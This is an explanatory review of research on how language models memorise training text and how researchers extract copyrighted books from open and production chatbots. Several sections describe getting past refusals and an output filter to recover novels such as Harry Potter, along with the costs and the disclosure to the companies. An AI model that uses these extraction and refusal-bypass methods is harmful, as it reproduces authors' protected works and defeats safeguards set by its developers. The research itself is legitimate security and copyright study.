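Repetition may become less necessary as models improve. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on random strings of 100 ones and zeros. Larger models needed fewer exposures per string, and all of them became faster at memorising with practice. Their largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some strings from a new set after one exposure. However, they counted a string as memorised at 90% accuracy, a looser standard than an exact match, and random bits lack the grammar and meaning of prose. Eichin and colleagues, working with real text, did not find that larger models memorise faster. Still, findings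 from a model with 6.9 billion parameters may not apply to one a hundred times larger.

### Memorising from near-duplicates

Slightly altered copies of a text also contribute to memorisation, as Liu and colleagues showed with a tweet. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured the size of this contribution in *The mosaic memory of large language models*. They wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens, made altered versions of each, and continued training four small models on data that included them. They then measured how well each model's probabilities distinguished the inserted passages from similar ones it had not seen, and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect.

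| Altered version | Worth, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| Paraphrase by another language model | 0.13–0.34 |

Two versions of a text, each with a tenth of its tokens changed, increased memorisation more than a single exact copy did. Paraphrases had relatively little effect, though it grew with the amount of wording they shared with the original. The models were mainly learning particular words in a particular order, which is the kind of memorisation that leads to verbatim output.

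Near-duplicates are common even in cleaned data. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a dataset already stripped of near-identical documents, for passages with about 1,000 exact copies. On average, each passage had around 4,000 further versions that differed by 14 edits or fewer per 100 tokens. Some came from Wikipedia articles on French communes, which repeat the same text and change only the name and a few details. About 2,500 versions differing by 20 edits or fewer would survive a filter for shared 50-token strings, which may explain why deduplication failed on the most common passages in C4.

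*Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) found that almost 30% of repeated passages in the Pile have at least one near-duplicate with four or fewer changed tokens. A passage that Carlini and colleagues recorded as having ten copies in their earlier estimates may therefore have had the same effect as fifteen or twenty.

### How much a model can store

A model's size limits how much text it can memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* using random tokens, because a model can predict those only by storing them. A token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries 11 bits of information. If a trained model assigns the correct token a probability of one half, identifying it takes one more bit, so the model has stored the other 10.

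The researchers added up the stored bits for larger and larger datasets until the total stopped growing. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits. Across models, the limit was roughly 3.6 bits per parameter.

Other estimates are lower. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) puts the capacity for factual knowledge at about 2 bits per parameter when a model has seen each fact 1,000 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the approach of Morris and colleagues with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. Nguyen and colleagues estimate 0.5 to 1 for their binary strings. The estimates evidently depend on the model, the data and the length of training.

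At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. Text cannot be compressed that much, so the model cannot have memorised most of its training data. When the researchers trained models on carefully deduplicated web text, the share of training passages that a model could complete fell as the dataset grew, until it was no higher than for passages outside the training data.

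This limit applies to the whole corpus, not to any one work, so it is less reassuring about copyright than is sometimes assumed. A novel of 80,000 words takes up about half a megabyte. Even at 0.5 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model would have room for about 1,000 such novels, uncompressed, if it stored nothing else. Real training data also contains many repeats, whereas the experiment used data with repeats removed.

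### Why famous works are copied most

A web collection may contain several editions and pirated copies of a famous novel, with its best-known passages also quoted on fan sites, in reviews and in study guides, while an obscure novel may occur once or not at all. In the experiments, models memorised repeated text and combined near-duplicates, so they should reproduce the famous novel far more often, and its most quoted pages most of all. A news agency story that dozens of websites reprint with small changes should likewise be more likely to be reproduced than an article on one local paper's site. Lee and colleagues found many such reprints in their news data, including pairs of articles that differed only in the dateline.

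Fame might also make a book's text easier to memorise because the model has been trained on more writing about the book. Wei and colleagues tested this by inserting passages from popular and unpopular out-of-copyright books equally often, after removing other matching documents from the corpus. The 1-billion-parameter model memorised both kinds about equally well, and the 8-billion-parameter model did only slightly better on the popular books. The number of copies therefore seems to matter much more than fame. Tests on published models are consistent with this, as Cooper and colleagues found the most memorisation in very popular books.

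Averages hide such differences between works, and a random sample may miss famous works altogether when they are rare. Suppose a model can reproduce 60% of the passages in each of the ten famous books in a collection of 10,000, and 0.1% of those in every other book. The average is about 0.16%, which is roughly 375 times too low for the famous books and somewhat too high for the others. A random sample of 100 books would have a 90% chance of including none of the famous ones, and the tester would then report 0.1%.

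### What small research models can show

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Because the researchers controlled the training data, they can show what causes memorisation. The effect of repetition has appeared in several model families and with different methods. The rates do not carry over to the largest current models. Those models have more parameters, which increases memorisation, but they also train on far more text, so each passage makes up a smaller share of it. The largest *Hubble* corpus has 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3 (2024).

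Very small models may also copy too rarely to measure. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model produced too few exact copies for a stable comparison, so the researchers had to use a looser measure of overlap. Researchers who test only such models could easily conclude that a training method prevents copying when it only raises the model size at which copying appears.

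The training method also matters, and can have more effect than either model size or repetition. *Apertus* is a pair of open models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained with a modified procedure that skips some tokens in each passage when adjusting the weights. The developers inserted passages from out-of-copyright books into the training data up to 128 times, and *Apertus* (2025) reports no verbatim memorisation in either model, even with prompts of up to 5,000 tokens. The slight differences that remained suggested that the models retained passages seen early in training better than those seen later, the opposite of what Wei and colleagues had found.

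Predicting how much of a book a production model has memorised requires knowing how many versions of the book were in the training data, when they appeared during training and how the developer trained the model. Companies seldom publish any of this, so the only way to find out how much the model has memorised is to test it on the book.

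## Attempts to recover whole books and articles from models

The first tests on published models recovered fragments. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues identified roughly 600 memorised passages in OpenAI's GPT-2. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and recovered more than 10,000 examples of training data for $200 in query fees, according to *Emergent Misalignment Through the Lens of Non-verbatim Memorization* (Mireshghallah, 2025). The longest was slightly over 4,000 characters, or perhaps 700 words, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

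In 2024, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr described an experiment that recovered pieces of New York Times articles from ChatGPT after fine-tuning it (training it further on a small set of new examples). Cooper, who worked with them, points out that the fine-tuned model was not the one the public was using.

The attacks on GPT-2 and ChatGPT collected whatever text the models output. They showed that models memorise, but revealed little about any particular novel. Later tests therefore start from a specific book.

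### Two hundred books and fourteen open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues took their 200 test books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. They drew half at random and chose the other half themselves, including famous novels, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

The researchers repeated their 50-token probability test at every tenth character of each book. *The Great Gatsby* alone required about 27,000 of these calculations. The full study included more than 3,000 experiments and would have taken a single graphics processor 394 days.

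The main result for each book is its *coverage*, the share of its text that lies in at least one 50-token continuation whose probability reaches a chosen minimum. The table compares the first *Harry Potter* novel with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 10% | Coverage at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
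| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models were trained on both books. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter* reached about 96% at the study's usual minimum of 0.1%, and the model had also memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Its coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books. It could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3.

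Llama 3.1 70B memorised 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while the similarly sized DeepSeek V1 67B memorised 4% and Qwen 2.5 72B memorised 6%. Newer Llama models typically memorised more of a given book than older ones of the same size.

Low coverage is weaker evidence than high coverage because it can depend on prompt length. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. But some long stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* were not recovered at any prompt length tested.

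Cooper and colleagues ran two negative controls. One used Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. The other tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. In both, the method detected only text that is common elsewhere, such as copyright notices, verses from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 Barack Obama speech. In one of the 2025 novels, the probabilities for all other text were at least a trillion times lower than the 0.1% minimum.

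These controls make the high figures hard to dispute, but isolated matches may still come from quotations of a book rather than the book itself. The seven largest models all memorised the same two passages of *Beloved*, and both contain famous lines that appear on many websites.

### A whole novel from its first words

High coverage does not mean anyone could extract the book from the model. A tester who works in 50-token steps needs at least half of the book to write the prompts and gets the other half in disconnected pieces. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to generate *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in one go.

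The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B the beginning of the novel's first line, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and had it write 50 tokens at a time. Once the text reached 3,000 tokens, the software dropped the oldest tokens as it added new ones, so the prompt soon consisted entirely of the model's own output. The software used beam search, which tracked eight likely continuations and finally chose the most probable. Beam search involves no random choice, so repeating the experiment with the same settings should produce the same text.

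The output was a near-exact copy of the 304-page novel, which has about 77,000 words. It scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Most of the differences were in spacing, capital letters and italics marks, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. The model also tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the researchers gave it a little help by having the software insert the next chapter heading.

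Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the other books they tested. The model was also unusually easy to work with because it was a base model, which continues any text it receives, and because the researchers could choose how the software picked each token. A company's chatbot has been further trained to converse and to refuse some requests, often has filters as well, and gives its users much less control.

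### Thirteen books and four production models

Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether similar recovery was possible from four production models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They chose 13 books, 11 of them in copyright in the United States, mostly because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily. The results are therefore likely to be much higher than for randomly chosen novels.

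For each book, the researchers gave the model a sentence or two from the opening and asked it to continue. If the answer roughly matched the original, they asked the model to keep going, sometimes hundreds of times, without giving it any more of the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the openings when simply asked, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, and the researchers had to get past those refusals. They also had to get past a filter that interrupted Gemini's later output.

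To score outputs of this length, the researchers used a measure they call near-verbatim recall, which they calculated in four steps:

1. The software finds the longest run of words that the book and the output share. It then searches the text before and after that run in the same way, which keeps all the matches in the book's order.
2. It joins neighbouring runs separated by no more than two words, then discards any block shorter than 20 words.
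3. It joins the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words, then discards any block shorter than 100 words.
4. It adds up the matching words in the blocks that are left and divides the total by the number of words in the book.

Suppose an output matches a book for 70 words, differs by one word, matches for another 12, differs for eight and then matches for 40. The second step joins the first two runs into a block of 82 words, and the third adds the 40-word run, so all 122 matching words count. If the last run were 15 words, the second step would discard it, the third would discard the remaining 82 words, and nothing would count. The measure is therefore far stricter than the usual 50-token standard, and it misses passages that the model reproduces in the wrong order.

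The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Share of the novel recovered | Longest near-verbatim block | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

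Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. The last two are in the public domain. Most of the other experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. None of the four models got past the first step with *The Duchess War*, a romance novel by Courtney Milan, or with a novel published at the end of July 2025, which the researchers used as a negative control.

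A low percentage can still represent a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, a very long book, which was about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0% of *Harry Potter*, or about 3,200 words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's version of *The Great Gatsby* contained 97.5% of the novel but was not a clean copy, because it repeated long stretches of the text.

Ahmed and colleagues warn repeatedly against reading the table as a ranking in which GPT-4.1 is the safest model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the worst. They tuned the settings separately for each model, and for each book they mostly reported the single run that recovered the most text. When they changed two of these settings on Gemini 2.5 Pro, they recovered very different shares of the same *Harry Potter* novel.

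GPT-4.1's 4.0% also reflects its refusal to continue after reproducing text from the first chapter of *Harry Potter*. The researchers recovered more text when they started again from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals. The 4.0% is therefore a minimum for what the model had memorised, and a fair comparison of the four models would need a larger study that tested them under the same conditions.

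Near-verbatim recall also does not count looser imitation. GPT-4.1 scored exactly zero on *A Game of Thrones*, yet it wrote a scene, in new wording, in which Ser Waymar, a character from the book's prologue, fights the same pale enemies in the same forest. A court might care about such text, but it is not evidence of word-for-word copying.

The researchers told all four companies about their findings on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chatbot. On 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

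### Correcting the model as it goes

In *RECAP*, Duarte, Li and colleagues (2025) divided each book into scenes and prompted a model to reproduce each one from its chapter title, characters, summary and first sentence. A second language model compared the attempt with the original and described what was missing or wrong, without quoting the book. The first model then tried again, up to five times.

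Researchers tested Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 on 15 copyrighted bestsellers, 15 public-domain books and 20 research papers. They scored the outputs with ROUGE-L, a measure from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Any two accounts of the same scene share many words in order, so a score of 0.46, for example, does not mean that the model copied 46% of the text.

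The average score for the copyrighted books was 0.09 when the researchers gave the model only an opening to continue. It rose to 0.26 when they supplied a summary, 0.37 when they also got past refusals, and 0.46 with the corrections. The full method scored 0.62 on public-domain books and 0.41 on the papers. Most of the benefit from the corrections came in the first round, and almost half of the passages did not improve.

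The corrections themselves might supply the text, so Duarte and colleagues tested five books published after the models were trained. They counted 40-token passages, allowing up to five wrong tokens, and found at most one per book and model. With Claude 3.7, they recovered about 3,000 passages from the first *Harry Potter* book, far too many for the corrections to explain. The best earlier method recovered 75 from the same model, which shows how much a result can depend on the tester's persistence.

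### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, March 2026) claims that fine-tuned models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book, the most contested figure in this literature. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn scene summaries into finished prose, as a commercial writing assistant might, then tested them on 81 books excluded from the fine-tuning data.

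For 30 of these books, the fine-tuning data consisted of other books by the same author. For the remaining 51, by 32 authors, it consisted only of books by Haruki Murakami. The researchers cut each test book into excerpts and had GPT-4o summarise each excerpt in about half its length. For each summary, they then asked the fine-tuned model 100 times to write the passage it described.

Liu and colleagues measured copying in two ways. The first was the longest unbroken run of copied words in a single output, which reached more than 460 words. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, reproduced more than 400 consecutive words of Joan Didion's essay on self-respect from a summary of it. The second, which they call book memorisation coverage, was the share of a book's words that appeared in a match of at least five words with any of the outputs. The 85–90% figure refers to this second measure.

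Cooper, a co-author of the studies on open-weight and production models, published a critique of the paper in September 2026, after people involved in lawsuits asked about using it as evidence. Cooper objected that five words is too short a match and that the summaries may supply the wording. Cooper also found that the measure counts a matching phrase once for every place it appears in the book. If a single output contains "two cups on the table" and the book uses that phrase six times, all six places count as memorised.

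In 24 of the paper's 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no output contained a run of more than 20 words from the excerpt it was meant to reproduce. Cooper also noticed that the published code included an instruction, not mentioned in the paper, for GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in the given order. That instruction makes it more likely that GPT-4o could rebuild short phrases from the summary alone.

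According to Cooper, Liu and colleagues should have run a negative control, repeating the whole procedure on books the models had never seen. They instead fine-tuned the models on synthetic stories and tested them on the same books as before. In their conference abstract, they described the result as "near-zero extraction". But GPT-4o's coverage of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* in that experiment was 19.4%, up from 6.3% before any fine-tuning, while its longest copied run stayed at 18 words. Cooper argues that they cannot treat 19.4% as near zero in a control and as a fifth of a book in the main results.

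The last objection concerns cost, which the paper did not report. The experiments generated the equivalent of more than 24,000 books. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o experiments alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book. The objection is that scattered fragments at that price don't support the paper's suggestion that people could use such outputs in place of the originals.

Cooper does accept that the long verbatim runs are real, because no model could produce 200 consecutive words of a novel from a summary by chance. Cooper also finds it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of memorised text in leading models.

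A version of the paper dated 6 November 2026 contains two tests that bear on the critique, and Liu and colleagues may have added them in response. The first measures chance matches by comparing each of 30 books with outputs that the models wrote for unrelated books. Coverage averaged 11.1%, compared with 35.2% in the main experiments for models fine-tuned on the same author and 48.5% for models fine-tuned on Murakami.

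Chance phrases therefore cannot explain most of the coverage, though they could account for nearly a third of the lower average. The test doesn't show how many matches come from book wording leaked through the summaries, because these outputs were generated from summaries of other books. Measuring that would require generating text from a summary of a book the model had not seen and comparing the output with that same book.

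In the second test, Liu and colleagues checked whether summaries that share more words with the original lead to more copying. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, they found almost no correlation, with every coefficient between −0.09 and 0.09. However, they measured copying by the longest run for each excerpt, so the result suggests that the summaries' wording doesn't explain the long runs, which Cooper had already accepted. It is weak evidence about the short matches that make up much of the coverage.

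Another of their findings is better evidence against leakage. About 40% of GPT-4o's copied runs of more than 20 words came from a part of the book other than the one summarized in the prompt, so the prompt is very unlikely to have supplied them.

The models have probably memorised much of the books with 85–90% coverage, since that is far above both the 11% expected by chance and the 19–28% that the three models reached on *The Handmaid's Tale* after synthetic fine-tuning. However, coverage does not measure the share of a novel that a user could read. Coverage between 20% and 50% is much harder to interpret, because some of those results include no long verbatim run.

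The long runs also help to explain why chatbots copy less than the base models they are built on. In a test of Llama 3.1 405B, the base model copied up to 2,680 words in a row and reached 92% coverage. Training the model to follow instructions reduced coverage to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning it on the summary task raised coverage again to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Despite the weaknesses of coverage as a measure, a rise this large suggests that the instruction training had mostly suppressed the text without removing it from the weights.

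Liu and colleagues also searched for the longest copied runs in two public web collections of about 4 trillion tokens each. Around 90% of the very longest had no exact match. Many more matched when the search ignored capitals and punctuation, but about 13% of runs over 150 words still did not. Since 80 of the 81 books are in at least one of two well-known pirate libraries, they infer that some of the models trained on complete pirated copies. This is reasonable circumstantial evidence, but the two web collections do not cover the whole web, and the companies may have used text that is in neither collection.

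### From recoverable text to everyday copying

These experiments show that some models, including some available to the public in 2025, had memorised whole novels closely enough for a determined tester to recover them. But researchers recovered little or no text from most of the books they tried, even though they often chose titles they expected the models to have memorised.

The effort and cost varied widely between models. Extracting a copy of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 258 attempts to get past the first refusal, then 480 more requests and about $120. Cooper and colleagues remark that there are easier ways to pirate a book. But Gemini 2.5 Pro produced three quarters of the same novel for $2.44, so cost does not reliably prevent extraction.

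Extraction tests do not show how often models reproduce memorised text in ordinary use. That rate depends on how often people send a prompt that could trigger a memorised passage and how often the model then reproduces it. The tests measure only the second, using prompts designed to extract such passages.

Suppose a model produced a long copied passage for half of all requests to continue a famous novel. If one request in a thousand were of that kind, 0.05% of all answers would contain such a passage. If one in a million were, the share would be 0.00005%, even though the model and its memorised text were the same.

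The models in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier, and companies can change a chatbot's refusals and filters at any time. The percentages therefore do not apply to chatbots in December 2026.

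## Copied text in answers to ordinary requests

Most chatbot users want things like a cover letter, an explanation or a story, and are not trying to recover the text of a novel. Most of the evidence on such requests comes from academic studies that give models everyday tasks and search the answers for existing text. One exception is a test of 68,000 outputs by OpenAI's expert in the New York litigation.

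### Fifteen everyday tasks

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave 3,696 prompts to eleven models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. The prompts covered 15 creative, argumentative and expository writing tasks. The creative tasks included short stories and travel blog posts, and the argumentative tasks included film reviews and recommendation letters. The expository tasks were tutorials, news articles, encyclopedia entries and answers to questions from a Reddit forum. Typical prompts were requests for a satire about bad coffee or a tutorial on changing a tyre.

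The training data is undisclosed, so the researchers searched 10 terabytes of public web text from March 2022 or earlier as a stand-in. For each answer, they calculated an *overlap rate*, the share of its characters that are part of a run of at least 50 characters appearing word for word in that web text. They discounted text that the model could have copied from the prompt.

Average overlap ranged from about 7% for the Gemini models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of "up to 15%". The overlap with the models' actual training data is probably higher, because some of that data is likely newer than March 2022.

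The amount of overlap depended more on the task than on the model. Expository writing produced three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing. Encyclopedia entries averaged more than 27% overlap, while half of the short stories written for a Reddit forum's prompts contained no match.

As a negative control, the researchers asked for news articles about real events from after the models' training ended, as well as events from before. Overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which is good evidence that memorisation contributes. But articles about the later events still had more than half as much overlap, even though the models could not have seen any coverage of them, presumably because news reports share so much standard phrasing.

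### What the 15% figure measures

Fifty characters is about eight words. Extraction research uses a 50-token threshold, which is three or four times as long, so the 15% figure is not comparable with the extraction rates for books.

Some eight-word matches are distinctive. Claude 3 Opus wrote "they had to be very careful not to let the German", which appears on only a handful of web pages. Many others are phrases anyone might write, such as "The sun was setting, casting long shadows across", from Claude 3 Haiku. Aerni and colleagues list ten randomly chosen matches for most of the models, and the majority look like stock phrases.

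The overlap rate is also the share of text that matches, not the share of answers that contain a copied passage. In a 2,000-character answer, a rate of 15% means 300 matching characters. These could be six stock phrases from six unrelated pages or a single passage of about 50 words. The rate is the same in both cases, though most readers would consider only the single passage to be copying.

The length of the longest match in each answer is more informative:

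| Shortest run that counts | Approximate length in words | Share of answers containing one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 characters | 5 | Almost all |
| 100 characters | 17 | About 2.5% |
| 1,000 characters | 170 | About 0.01% |

By the usual 50-token standard, fewer than 2.5% of the answers contained a copied passage. One in 10,000 contained a copied passage of at least 170 words.

The long copies include 1,024 characters of code in a Claude 3 Haiku tutorial on setting up a web server, and 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes in an answer from Claude 3 Opus. A few answers consisted almost entirely of existing text, often joined from several pages. Of the longest matches from each of nine models, six contained code, although none of the 15 tasks was a programming task. Other matches were quotations, such as a politician's statement to the press, and the models sometimes credited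 these to the wrong person or to nobody.

### Comparison with human writing

People use stock phrases too, so Aerni and colleagues ran the same search on human writing. They used 1,000 short stories and 1,000 explanations from Reddit, and 4,388 film reviews from IMDb, all newer than the models' training data. The median overlap was zero for all three kinds of human text, but as high as 7.5% for some models. Part of this gap may come from the informal style of Reddit posts, since a typo or slang word breaks an exact match.

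The film reviews were an exception. Because some reviewers had plagiarised, human reviews averaged over 7% overlap even though the median was zero. The researchers checked 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap and found that 101 copied older IMDb reviews and 21 copied reviews from other sites.

Comparing model output with known training data gives similar results. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, indexed all 334 billion tokens of the Pile. They then compared 500 texts that Pythia 12B wrote without a prompt with Reddit posts and scientific papers from after the Pile was assembled, measuring how many runs of a given length did not appear in the Pile.

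| Length of run | New in Pythia 12B's text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

The model produced slightly more new token pairs than people did, but 7% of its ten-token runs appeared in the training data, compared with 2% for people. Its longest match was 376 tokens, and the longest human match was 66. Many of the model's matches were licence notices and boilerplate code, including part of an Apache licence that occurs 45,000 times in the Pile.

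The comparison between the model and people depends heavily on which human text is used. Merrill and colleagues also tried the Pile's own test set as the human baseline. A quarter of its documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data, apparently because the Pile contains duplicates. Against that baseline, the model would have looked more original than people.

Larger Pythia models copied more than smaller ones. Copying also increased at lower *temperature* settings, which make a model favour the most probable tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, only 71% of Pythia's ten-token runs were new. Aerni and colleagues found that temperature had almost no effect on how much chatbots copied, possibly because the chatbots' training and the user's request already narrow the choice of words.

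In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) combined many match lengths into one score, the Creativity Index. For each minimum length, they calculated the share of a text's words that lie outside every run of at least that many words matching existing web pages. The score is the sum of these shares. For example, if 40% of the words lie outside all matches of five or more words, and 60% outside all matches of six or more, both percentages are added to the score, along with the shares for longer minimum lengths. A higher score means that less of the text could be assembled from existing web pages.

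The researchers compared text from ChatGPT, Llama 2 Chat and other models of that period with published novels, poems and famous speeches. They removed web pages that copied or quoted the human works, because those works would otherwise have scored zero. The human texts scored 66.2% higher on average, with the largest gap for speeches and the smallest for poems. When close paraphrases also counted as matches, the gap for novels rose from 52.2% to 102.5%. The human texts were by professional writers, however, and the average person's emails might score much lower.

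The index fell by an average of 30.1% after developers trained models on human ratings of their answers. This is compatible with the finding that instruction training greatly reduced Llama 3.1 405B's copying from books, because the index is sensitive to short phrases, while the book tests measured copying from particular works. A chatbot can use more stock phrases than its base model and still reproduce fewer novels.

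Low overlap with existing text also does not show that a text is creative. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), expert writers made 8,618 judgements of human and AI text. About 91% of the expressions with the rarest wording were not judged creative.

### Asking for original text

Asking models for original text reduced copying but did not eliminate it in tests by Aerni and colleagues. On 11 of their 15 tasks, they added an instruction to write text "completely original and free from any existing text on the Internet". Average overlap fell from around 16% to around 6% for the Llama models and by at least three percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. Very long copies became rarer, but the models still occasionally reproduced runs of 600 to 700 characters, or more than 100 words.

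Asking a model to be creative seems to reduce copying less than asking it to avoid existing phrases. Lu and colleagues told ChatGPT to "be bold and creative" and tried several similar prompts, but found no significant effect on its Creativity Index. The two studies used different models and measures, but the difference in instructions may also matter. A model can avoid existing phrases by choosing odder wording, whereas a request for creativity may just produce prose in the usual creative style.

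An instruction not to copy cannot help much when the model cannot detect that its output is memorised text. This could explain why the average amount of copying fell much more reliably than the length of the longest copies.

### Newer models

In *StoryScope*, a study of AI fiction, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models. They had a model infer a writing prompt from each of more than 10,000 published short stories, then gave the prompts to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They compared each generated story with the published story that its prompt came from.

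Of 50,672 generated stories, 352 (0.70%) shared an unusual run of 13 words with the original. This count excludes matches no greater than those between unrelated stories. A stricter test required several shared phrases and an identical run of at least 30 tokens. The proportion of stories that met this test ranged from 0.07% for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 to 0.32% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The strongest matches were mostly with frequently reprinted classics such as *The Yellow Wallpaper*, *Heart of Darkness* and *The Legend of Sleepy Hollow*, as expected from the experiments on repetition. These works are out of copyright in the United States.

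These rates may overestimate or underestimate how often models copy text in response to ordinary fiction requests. Describing the premise of a particular story in the prompt makes the model more likely to reproduce that story, but Russell and colleagues searched only the paired story, so they would have missed a paragraph copied from any other book. The results also can't show whether models have improved since 2024, because Aerni and colleagues searched the whole web collection and used a different threshold.

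### Plots and characters

*CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) measured both word-for-word copying and the copying that occurs when a story closely follows a novel without sharing a sentence with it. The word-for-word test gave models 200 words from one of 16 copyrighted novels and counted a copy when the output nearly matched the next 50 words. The models therefore continued a supplied passage rather than answering an ordinary request.

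The test of plots and characters was closer to normal use. Models received a story opening based on an event in one of 118 copyrighted novels and were told to write an original story. Software compared the result with about 20 events and nine characters from a study guide. A story counted if it shared more than five events or more than three characters with the novel. Names already in the prompt did not count.

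| Model | Near-exact text | Shared events | Shared characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The columns come from different tasks, so a model with 4.5% for characters and 0.4% for text doesn't necessarily copy characters eleven times as often. Comparing models within a column is more informative. GPT-4 Turbo copied less text than GPT-3.5 Turbo but more events and characters. When Chen and colleagues blocked Llama 3 70B from repeating exact runs of words from the books, near-exact copying dropped from 10.5% to 0.6%, while shared events stayed at about 7%.

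The figures for characters are more reliable than those for events. Human annotators disagreed with about a third of the events that the software detected, but with only 7% of the characters. The study also had no control using novels the models had never seen, and a model given a novel's opening may produce some of the same events because they follow naturally from it. It is much less likely to produce three or four more of the novel's character names by chance.

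### Borrowed ideas in AI-written research

Researchers can also plagiarise ideas and methods without copying any distinctive wording. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts in language technology to look for uncredited borrowing in 50 AI-written research documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of these, all new proposals, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other 14 were examples that two earlier projects had published to demonstrate their systems.

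The experts scored each document from 1 (original) to 5 (its method corresponds step by step to that of one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier works. For every score of 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi contacted the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed.

The authors confirmed 12 cases, seven among the 36 new proposals and five among the 14 published examples. These made up 24% of the documents, or 36% including cases in which the researchers could not reach the authors.

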